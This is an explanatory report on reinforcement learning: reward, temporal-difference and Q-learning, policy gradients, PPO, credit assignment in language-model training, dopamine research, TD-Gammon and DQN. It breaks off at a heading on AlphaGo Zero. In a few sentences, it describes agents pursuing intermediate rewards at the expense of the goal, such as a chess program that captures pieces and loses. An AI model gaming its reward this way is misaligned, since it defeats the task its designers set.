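# Reinforcement learning as a route to general AI: reward, trial and error, and human feedback

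## What reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. The system has to find the correct move by trial, because nobody shows it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, name two features that distinguish RL from other machine learning: trial-and-error search, and rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, lists uses including the board game Go, robot hands, chip design, internet advertising and chatbots.

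### The loop of observation, action and reward

Sutton and Barto work through a numerical example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its control program checks whether the battery is high or low, then chooses to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to the charger. The robot gets a can or doesn't, and the battery drains a little. The program receives a reward of +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise. It then checks the battery again and makes its next choice.

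The *agent* is the system that chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything outside it that responds to them. The border between the two does not follow the robot's casing. Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything that the agent cannot change at will, so the motors and the battery fall outside the agent, and so does the calculation of the reward. They place the reward there on purpose, because it defines the task. (That is a convention of the theory. Whether a real system can get at its own score is a separate question.)

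A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each possible action. With a low battery, for example, the robot might recharge 70% of the time, wait 20% and search 10%. The *reward* is a single number that scores what the agent has just done. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on. Training should raise the return, even if the agent has to give up an immediate reward.

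Later rewards often count for less in that total, a practice called *discounting*. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on, the return G is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that every successful search finds exactly one can, and compare two runs of three decisions that start from a full battery. A reckless robot searches three times and runs flat on the third, for rewards of 1, 1 and −3. A cautious one searches, recharges and searches again, for 1, 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the reckless run has a return of −0.53 and the cautious run 1.81. At γ = 0.2 the order flips, to 1.08 against 1.04, because a disaster two steps away now hardly counts. So the discount rate is part of the task that the designer sets, and a low one produces short-sighted behaviour. It also keeps the arithmetic finite. An agent that ran forever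 on a reward of 1 per step would have an infinite total, but at γ = 0.9 the sum is 10.

### Copying, predicting and trying

Most machine learning gives the learner more information than a score. In *supervised learning*, a person supplies examples that each pair a situation with the right answer, and the system adjusts until it reproduces those answers and can extend them to new cases. *Imitation learning* applies the same procedure to recordings of an expert at work, such as what a driver saw and how far the driver turned the wheel. A well-known weakness is that a learner that makes small errors soon reaches situations for which it has no example. A competent driver rarely drifts off the road, for instance, so the recordings hardly show how to get back onto it. Sutton and Barto note more generally that it is often impractical to obtain examples that are both correct and representative of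 everything an agent will meet.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing. No one has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever the writer put next.

An RL agent receives a reward for the action it took, rather than the right answer or the next word. Sutton and Barto call this feedback evaluative, and the feedback in supervised learning instructive. If the can robot waits and gets 0, it can't tell from that number that searching would have brought 1. The agent therefore has to try actions that look worse than the one it currently rates best, in case they are better, and each trial may reduce its reward. Sutton and Barto describe this conflict between exploring other actions and exploiting the best known one as unresolved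 after decades of mathematical work.

A score also gives the learner little information. A model that pretrains on a thousand-word article is given the correct word at every position, whereas a model that writes its own thousand-word answer may get one number for the whole answer. The advantage is that nobody needs to know the right action in advance, only to recognise a good result. Learning from a score also doesn't make an expert's performance the target, as copying does, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want machines to surpass their teachers.

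In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton describes language models as mimics, trained on what a person did in a given situation, while an RL agent learns from what happens when it acts. Patel replied that imitation is a useful start, because a model that has learned from it already gets some answers right, and rewards can strengthen those.

### Neural networks and language models as policies

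In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, and Sutton and Barto recount how it worked. Each possible position had its own box of coloured beads, with one colour for each move. To move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used in play or removed some, depending on the result. The mix of beads in the boxes was the policy, which anyone could inspect by opening the boxes and counting the beads.

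However, each box learned separately, which does not scale to a game like backgammon, where a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁰ positions. Modern systems replace the boxes with a *neural network*, a long formula containing many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Training the network means changing these parameters. The network takes the situation as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and outputs another list, such as a probability for each action. Because the network uses the same parameters for every situation, an adjustment made after one position also changes its response to similar ones, including positions it has never processed. The usual notation is π(a | s, θ), the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s when the parameters have the values θ.

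A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the RL loop, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A *base model*, meaning a model after pretraining and before any RL, is therefore already a policy that imitates human writing. RL can start from this policy instead of one that produces random strings.

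### From the puzzle box to the Turing Award

Psychologists studied trial-and-error learning before computers existed. Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box with a latched door. A cat struggled until it happened to move the latch. On later trials, according to Dallas Baptist University's *Thorndike's Puzzle Box*, it gave up the moves that had failed and soon used the one that had worked. In 1911 Thorndike generalised this as the law of effect, under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. He later revised the law, and learning theorists have argued over its versions ever since, but Sutton and Barto report that it is still widely regarded as a basic principle behind much behaviour.

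Alan Turing applied the idea to machines. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said in a 1947 lecture that ACM's announcement quotes. A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery*, he discussed teaching simple machines by rewards and punishments. In one design, which Sutton and Barto reproduce, the machine chose at random wherever it had no settled action and recorded the choice provisionally. A pain signal erased all the provisional records, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. By 1950 Turing had tried this kind of teaching with modest success. He had also recognized that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of them it receives. He concluded that the teacher would also need another channel, such as instructions in a language. Today's language models have a similar channel, since they learn from human text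 before they receive any reward.

The first striking result came from draughts. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, showed that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without specifying how much each one mattered or whether it helped or hurt. Outplaying the programmer is a modest standard compared with expert play, but the result weakened the old objection that a machine can do only what its maker already knows how to do.

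Little followed for two decades. According to Sutton and Barto, many researchers in those years used the language of reward and punishment but were building supervised systems. Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton revived the subject at the University of Massachusetts, on a project to test the ideas of A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist. Klopf believed that neurons were hedonists, according to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM. In the early 1980s Barto and Sutton began formulating RL as a general problem. They used the mathematics of *Markov decision processes*, which describe choices in a partly random world where the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. The standard theory assumed that the agent knew how its world worked. Barto and Sutton allowed both the environment and the rewards to be unknown. ACM says the method applies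 widely because it requires so little information and because the mathematics is general. In March 2025 ACM named them the winners of the 2024 Turing Award.

### Where the reward comes from

The reinforcement learning loop doesn't specify who or what produces the reward. In the oldest approach, the designer programs it. Sutton and Barto's typical examples include a reward proportional to forward motion for a robot learning to walk, −1 for every step spent inside a maze, and, in chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. They advise designers to reward the result rather than the steps expected to lead to it, because a chess program rewarded for captures might find ways to take pieces but lose the game.

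For many tasks no one can write such a formula. A helpful reply or a tactful letter is easier to recognise than to define, but people can provide the reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is RL in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the system's outputs. According to ACM, OpenAI trained ChatGPT in two phases, the second of which used RLHF. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) calls RLHF a key method for training large language models. RLHF is only one form of RL, distinguished by the source of its reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from wins and losses, which the rules of Go determine without human judgement.

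The third source is an automatic check on finished work. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, runs tests on computer code, or checks a proof line by line. The result is a *verifiable reward*. Such rewards matter most for reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* lists two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, among the advances that grew out of Barto and Sutton's methods. Programmed scores and automatic checks overlap, since a computer can verify a checkmate too. Human judgement differs more from both, because it can grade tasks that no program can and introduces human error as well as human taste.

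### General AI and the claim about reward

People use the phrase general AI loosely. Communications of the ACM describes it as a machine that can understand anything a human can. Sutton prefers to talk about goals. In his conversation with Patel, he cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Here, *general AI* similarly means a system that can achieve a wide variety of goals in varied settings, at or above human level. Achievement is easier to test than understanding, but this definition is not quite neutral when combined with Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Anyone who accepts both already has considerable reason to favour RL before looking at any evidence.

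This report examines the claim that learning from reward is a main route to general AI. The strongest version is that reward is enough by itself. A milder version, now more common, is that learning from reward is the stage that takes a system beyond what it can learn by predicting human text.

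## How rewards change behaviour

A chess program that loses on move 60 may have made its decisive mistake on move 23, but it receives only a −1 at the end, which applies equally to every move. The learner must distribute credit for the result among the many decisions that may have helped produce it. In 1961 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called this the *credit-assignment problem*. Sutton and Barto regard every method in their textbook as, in a sense, an attempt to solve it.

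In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define credit assignment as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is difficult because feedback can be delayed and noisy and seldom indicates its cause, so a lucky result can look like a skilful one. Many actions also make no difference to the outcome. In their example of a small maze, the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the reward, so a learner that credited every move equally would reinforce irrelevant ones. Pignatelli and colleagues add that researchers still lack an agreed mathematical definition of credit, although they have several working substitutes.

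Reinforcement learning uses two families of methods. Value methods estimate how much reward each situation or action is likely to lead to, and the agent picks the actions with the highest estimates. Policy methods directly adjust the probability of each action. Many modern systems combine the two.

### Estimating what a situation is worth

A *value function*, V(s), estimates the return an agent can expect from a situation s under its current policy. The simplest way to build one is to average recorded returns. Each time the can-collecting robot has a full battery, its program could record the total reward over the rest of the shift, and the average of those totals would approach the value of a full battery. Sutton and Barto call this a *Monte Carlo* method. It can't learn anything until the shift ends, and each total is affected by chance events at every later step.

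The *Bellman equation*, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, offers a shortcut. The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation. The same relation must hold on average, and therefore for true values:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s brings the reward r and the next situation s′, and the second sum runs over every pair of s′ and r. Sutton and Barto give an example on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent moves at random in four directions and γ is 0.9. The four neighbours of the centre square have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, and moving to them brings no reward. Their average value is 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the centre's value of 0.7.

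For an agent that always acts as well as possible, the equation uses the value of the best action instead of the average over actions. Solving this version gives an optimal policy. However, an exact solution requires full knowledge of the probabilities p, enough computing power to handle every situation, and a description of the situation that omits nothing relevant. Sutton and Barto note that real tasks rarely satisfy all three conditions.

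*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* uses the same relation without knowing p. In their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, Sutton and Barto single it out as the idea most "central and novel to reinforcement learning". After each step, the learner makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α (alpha), the *step size*, sets how far to move. The quantity R + γV(s′) is the target, and the whole bracket is the *TD error*. Suppose that the current estimate is 0.5, the step earns a reward of 0, and the next situation has an estimated value of 0.8. With a discount rate of 0.9 the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.22. With a step size of 0.1 the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

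The estimate rose although the agent received no reward, because the agent had reached a place that it already rated highly. On later visits, the higher estimate will raise the estimates for the situations that lead to it. In this way, credit for a distant reward travels backwards one step at a time. Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s contained a version of this idea.

Sutton and Barto compare Monte Carlo and temporal-difference (TD) learning using a commuter who leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the commuter is stuck behind a truck and expects the drive to take another 10 minutes. It takes 13. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the commuter gets home, then finds that the first estimate was 8 minutes too low. A TD learner corrects that estimate while the commuter is still behind the truck. The 10 minutes elapsed plus the 10 expected give a target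 of 20 minutes, so the first estimate appears to be 5 minutes too low.

The drawback of correcting early is that the target contains another estimate, and mistakes in that estimate spread to its neighbours. Statisticians call such a systematic error *bias*. But the target depends on luck in only one step instead of a whole journey, which usually makes learning faster.

### Q-learning

Knowing the value of situations doesn't tell an agent what to do unless it can also predict where each action leads. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, removes the need for that prediction by estimating a value Q(s, a) for each action in each situation. The update is

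Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. To act, the agent looks up the action with the highest value. The target assumes that the best-looking action comes next, whatever the agent really does, so the agent can learn about ideal behaviour while still experimenting. If the estimates sit in a table, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the true optimal values.

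That guarantee applies to the end result of learning, and the agent may do badly before then. Sutton and Barto tested Q-learning on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gave a reward of −1, a fall gave −100, and the agent made a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning found the shortest path, which ran along the cliff edge, and the agent's random moves sometimes sent it over. Sarsa, a related method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

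Taking the maximum also causes errors when the estimates are noisy, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. In another of Sutton and Barto's tests, going right gave a reward of 0, while going left led to a choice among many actions that each gave an average reward of −0.1. Q-learning went left much more often at first, because one of the many actions nearly always had a positive estimate by chance. Keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, removed most of the problem.

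### Dopamine and the prediction error

Neuroscientists have found a signal in animal brains that resembles the TD error. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported on dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive, and their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward came.

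The update rule produces the same pattern. A surprise reward makes the target higher than the estimate, so the error is positive. Once the animal has learned what a cue means, value jumps at the cue, and the reward only matches the estimate. If the reward doesn't come, the target is lower than the estimate and the error is negative. The timing matches too. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes how a delayed reward produces a dip in firing when it was due and a burst when it arrives.

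Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is not a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Dudhabhate and Costa report that Steinberg and colleagues got rats to learn about the second cue by stimulating their dopamine neurons with light, as though the food had been a surprise. Suppressing the neurons had the effect of a negative error. These interventions are stronger evidence than the original recordings, which could have reflected something that merely accompanies learning.

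Researchers have since qualified the simple account. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't carry anything like a reward prediction error. In 2013 one group found that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, whereas the classic model predicts no response. Some theorists can reproduce the climb by changing how value grows as the animal nears the goal, but others read it as a sign of motivation. Dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, which a model that represents value as a single number can't explain.

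Other results challenge the theory itself. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue that some predictions of TD learning conflict with experiments and that earlier models made unrealistic assumptions about how the brain represents time. They propose a different mechanism that learns those representations. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. Mice given more pairings per hour therefore learned no more in that hour, although standard models predict that they would.

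Some work still supports the TD account. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* treats brief bursts of dopamine specifically as TD errors, which let the brain connect events far apart in time. But Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a framework that will either substantially improve the TD account or abandon it. The dopamine finding moderately supports the case that reward is a route to general intelligence, because brains appear to use something like a prediction error in some of their learning. They also learn associations without any reward, and dopamine seems to be involved in that too, so the evidence does not show that animal intelligence comes from reward alone.

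### Adjusting the policy directly

Value methods can fail if their estimates rank the actions wrongly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that Q-learning with neural networks fails on many simple problems and is poorly understood. Policy methods don't need this ranking, and they can learn to mix actions in particular proportions, as a poker player must in order to bluff. Mixing helps in one of Sutton and Barto's test corridors, where three squares look identical to the agent but one reverses the controls. An agent that goes right 59% of the time gets out in about 12 steps on average, while one that goes right 95% of the time needs more than 44.

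The basic policy method is *REINFORCE*, which Ronald Williams developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Take a policy that picks an answer x with probability π(x), where each answer earns a fixed reward r(x). The average reward is

J = Σ π(x) r(x)

Training should move the parameters θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which mathematicians call the *gradient* and write ∇J. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

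∇J = Σ r(x) ∇π(x)

This sum covers every possible answer, and the learner can try only a few. The trick is to multiply and divide each term by π(x):

∇J = Σ π(x) · r(x) · ∇π(x)/π(x)

Each term now carries the weight π(x), which is how often the policy produces that answer anyway. The learner can therefore sample answers and average what it finds. Since ∇π(x)/π(x) equals ∇ ln π(x), the update after one sample is

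θ ← θ + α r(x) ∇ ln π(x)

The update makes the sampled answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. Dividing by π(x) corrects for how often the policy samples each answer. Without it, answers that the policy already favours would receive more updates and could end up the most likely even if they scored worse.

The same formula works for a long series of actions. The probability of the whole series is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The formula doesn't require knowing how the environment works or computing the slope of the reward, so a pass-or-fail test of a computer program can train a neural network even though the test result has no slope.

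### Why a baseline helps

If every reward is positive, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of every answer it samples, good or bad. Better answers eventually win because they get larger increases, but progress is erratic. To fix this, we subtract a *baseline* b, typically the average reward, so that the update depends on r(x) − b. Answers that score above the average then become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

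Subtracting a baseline b doesn't change the average direction of the update. The baseline's average contribution is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers, only one of them correct. It stores one adjustable preference per answer, starting at 0. To turn the preferences into probabilities, it raises the number e to each preference and divides each result by their total (the *softmax* function), so each answer starts with a probability of 1/3. The policy samples the correct answer and receives a reward of 1, which exceeds the baseline, the expected reward of 1/3, by 2/3.

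For this kind of policy, the gradient of ln π is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for the sampled answer's preference and −1/3 for each of the others. With a step size of 1, the sampled answer's preference rises by 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444, and each of the others falls by 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.222. e^0.444 is 1.56 and e^(−0.222) is 0.80, so the new probability of the correct answer is 1.56 / (1.56 + 0.80 + 0.80), or about 0.49.

If the policy had sampled a wrong answer, with a reward of 0, plain REINFORCE would have left the policy unchanged, because it multiplies the update by the reward. With the baseline, the wrong answer's probability falls to 0.26 and the other two rise to 0.37. The correct answer's preference gains 0.222 per sample on average, with or without the baseline. Without it, the gain is 0.667 when the sampled answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. With it, the gains are 0.444 and 0.111, so their variance,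 or scatter around the average, is four times smaller.

Sutton and Barto observed the effect on problems where the typical reward was about +4. A learner with a baseline performed just as it would have with rewards centred on zero, and a learner without one did much worse.

### Actors, critics and limits on each step

A single average makes a poor baseline when some situations are much more promising than others. A reward of 1 is disappointing in a winning position but excellent in a losing one. So the baseline should be the value of the current situation, V(s), which is how well the policy does from there on average. An action's *advantage* is the difference between how well it does and V(s).

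*Actor-critic* methods learn a policy, called the actor, together with a value function, called the critic, that scores the actor's choices. In the simplest version, the TD error serves as the advantage. In the TD example above, the error of 0.22 would make the action that led to the better situation more likely before any reward arrived. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used a method of this type in 1983 to balance a pole on a moving cart. The critic reduces noise but adds inaccuracies of its own, so practical systems often blend one-step estimates with estimates that cover more steps, with a setting that controls the mix.

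Even a good estimate of the gradient is reliable only close to the policy that collected the data. After a large change, the policy encounters situations that the data barely covered. A worse policy also collects worse data for the next update, so performance can keep getting worse. Collecting data takes time, so engineers want to reuse each batch for several updates. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often led to destructively large changes in the policy.

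Their answer was *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Let ρ (rho) be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε (epsilon) is typically 0.2. Suppose that the correct answer from the worked example has a probability of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3. The objective improves as its probability climbs to 0.40, which is 1.2 times 1/3, and then goes flat, so that sample no longer pushes the probability up. For a wrong answer the downward push stops at 0.27. If other updates have accidentally made a good answer much less likely, the "min" leaves the push in place so that the answer can recover. Clipping removes the incentive for a big change but doesn't make one impossible, since a single large step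 can still overshoot.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same method with no limit on the changes averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. That negative average was due to one task, a running robot called half cheetah. Methods that penalised large changes instead of clipping them scored between 0.62 and 0.74, so having some limit mattered more than its exact form. Across 49 Atari video games, PPO, which was simple to program, beat two rival policy methods on 30 games by average score over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learning. By score at the end of training, however, a rival called ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19.

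*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to clipping, which it describes as an approximation, one that takes little compute, to a *trust region* (a hard limit on how much the policy may change).

### A language model under reward

The same method applies to a language model, with each token as an action. Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that the reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the REINFORCE update is a sum with one term per token. If an answer scores above the baseline, the update raises the probability of every token in it, weighting each token equally, including those in any false start that the model later corrected.

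Giving every token in an answer equal credit can still work. Over many answers, tokens that occur about as often in failures as in successes receive pushes in both directions that roughly cancel, leaving the difference between good answers and bad ones. Zhang calls this equal treatment a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts. A critic could in principle give each token its own credit, but researchers dispute how accurate such critics are for language models. Some methods, such as GRPO, drop the critic and use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

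Longer attempts make this problem worse. An easy mathematics problem may take about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek's R1 model averages about 23,000 on problems from a 2025 American competition. Agents that browse the web or repair software work over many turns. Zhang cites one software-repair set-up in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn, then does dozens of things correctly but still fails the task, all of these actions get the same penalty.

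Much of an agent's environment is also hidden from it, and Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose that an agent restarts a server exactly when a hidden fault is present, which happens in half of all runs, and that every run succeeds. The faulty runs might have failed without the restart, or the fault might have been harmless and a restart would have ruined the healthy runs. The log is identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to restore the exact earlier state, try both actions and compare the results, which isn't always possible with live websites and outside services.

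Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a representative method, which combines credit for the whole run with credit for individual steps. The balance at a given step depends on how improbable the model's own response was. On the ALFWorld and WebShop benchmarks, the method had the highest average success rates of those compared, with fairly small models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The number of competing methods suggests that nobody has a general solution yet.

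### Exploration and getting stuck

Credit assignment can't help with an action that the agent never tries. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.2, while option B gives 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the higher average. If B gives nothing on its only trial, which happens half the time, the agent chooses A forever and gets 0.2 per turn, when B would have averaged 0.5. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never tries B again.

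Sutton and Barto compared learners on 2,000 problems with ten options each, adding random noise to every reward and giving each learner 1,000 turns per problem. A *greedy* learner, which always took the option with the best average so far, found the best option in only about a third of the problems. It earned roughly 1 per turn, out of a possible 1.55. Learners that picked at random 10% or 1% of the time eventually did better. The 10% learner usually found the best option sooner, but it could never choose it more than 91% of the time because it kept picking at random even after finding it. The 1% learner improved more slowly but would have overtaken the 10% learner in a longer test.

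Policy methods explore by sampling actions from their own probabilities, so they can get stuck in a similar way. If a mediocre action happens to earn high rewards early on, its probability rises, and the agent may rarely try a better one again. Schulman and colleagues therefore allow for an *entropy bonus* in PPO, an extra term that favours policies whose probabilities remain spread out. If the bonus is too large, the agent keeps acting randomly when it should be using what it has learned.

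Random exploration would be hopeless in language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. Starting from a base model avoids most of this problem, but if the model gives a solution a tiny probability, that solution may never appear in the samples, in which case no reward can reinforce it.

### What makes learning slow

Rare rewards can prevent a model from learning. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a success. In the other 94% of batches, every attempt scores 0. If the baseline is the batch average, every advantage is also 0, so the update changes nothing and the computing time is wasted. The model also learns nothing from a problem it always solves, so the difficulty of the training tasks matters a great deal.

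When the agent does receive rewards, the resulting gradient is noisy. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many samples. Smaller steps limit the damage from a misleading batch but slow progress when the batch is right. Baselines, critics and clipping make better use of the same samples, but they don't give the agent a success to learn from if it hasn't had one.

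Long sequences make both problems worse. Suppose a corridor has 100 steps with a reward at the end, and every value estimate starts at 0. With one-step TD learning, the first successful run changes only the estimate for the last position before the reward. Each further run extends the changes back by one position, so the estimate for the start doesn't change until the hundredth. Discounting weakens the signal further. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for less than 0.00003. Using the full return instead updates the estimate for every step after one run, but it mixes the effect of each action with the luck of all the others. Designers can speed up learning by adding rewards for intermediate progress, but the agent may then pursue those rewards at the expense of the goal, like the chess program that takes pieces and loses the game.

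## Learning games from reward, and the claim that reward is enough

Games remove several obstacles that make learning from reward slow. A computer can play thousands of games an hour, the rules determine who won, and a program that plays against itself produces a winner in most games, so it never waits long for a success to learn from. Over three decades, researchers used games to test how much a machine could learn from reward. In 2021, four of them argued that reward could also be enough for general intelligence.

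### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players race their pieces around a board according to the dice, and a player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back. Each turn has 21 possible dice results and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking far ahead takes too much computation, and a program has to judge positions well instead. Gerald Tesauro of IBM first tried imitation with Neurogammon, a program that learned from recorded expert games. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad but played only at a strong intermediate level.

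His next program used temporal-difference learning, as Tesauro (1995) describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. A neural network took in the position and estimated the chances of four results: an ordinary win or a double-value win for either side. The program played both sides, scoring the position that each legal move would produce and choosing the move that scored best. Training moved the last estimate of each game towards the actual result. It also passed part of each correction back to earlier positions, multiplying it by a number λ (lambda) for each move back. If λ were 0.7, a correction would reach the position three moves earlier at 0.7³, or about a third of its strength.

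The network began with random parameters, so it played its first games randomly, and some lasted thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board matched Neurogammon. Tesauro then added the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, and the program surpassed every earlier one. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, with more training and a short look-ahead, lost by a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. Forty games is a small sample for a dice game, but Robertie estimated that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans.

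TD-Gammon also changed how experts played backgammon. For about 30 years, they had answered certain opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed but promising point, and a program that only copied them would have done the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a more cautious move with the back pieces. After a few top players tried it, the old move virtually disappeared from tournaments.

Tesauro thought that the program's success was partly due to features of backgammon. The dice lead a learner into varied positions and bring even random games to an end, so the learner always gets a reward. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, far too much for master play, but similar positions had similar errors, so the program still ranked its moves correctly. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful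 Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair started with a network whose parameters were all zero and improved it through self-play with simple hill-climbing, without any reinforcement learning. It still became competitive. Self-play in a game with these features may therefore have mattered as much as the learning rule.

### Atari games from the screen

For years afterwards, most successes still depended on hand-designed features. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DeepMind's *deep Q-network* (DQN), which received only the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN used Q-learning, with a neural network in place of the table of values, and made some random moves to explore. DeepMind extended it to 49 games in 2015.

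This combination tends to be unstable. Consecutive frames of a video game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to one part of the game and can lose what it learned about the rest. DQN therefore stored its experience and trained on random samples of it, a technique called *experience replay*. When the developers switched it off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

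DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games, but trained a separate network on each. To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers put random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

For example, if random play earned 200 points and the tester 1,200, a DQN score of 900 would count as 70%. Across the set of games, DQN performed at a level comparable to the tester's. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which replicated the work, notes that DQN beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on nearly all the games.

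DQN did badly where rewards were rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, and random exploration almost never completes the series. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got substantially better results by starting the learner from positions that human players had reached, which replaced the exploration it couldn't manage. Designers also help by building assumptions about images into a network. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, gave similar assumptions to much simpler linear learners and reported state-of-the-art play. Some of DQN's success therefore came from its design rather than from what it learned.

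### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

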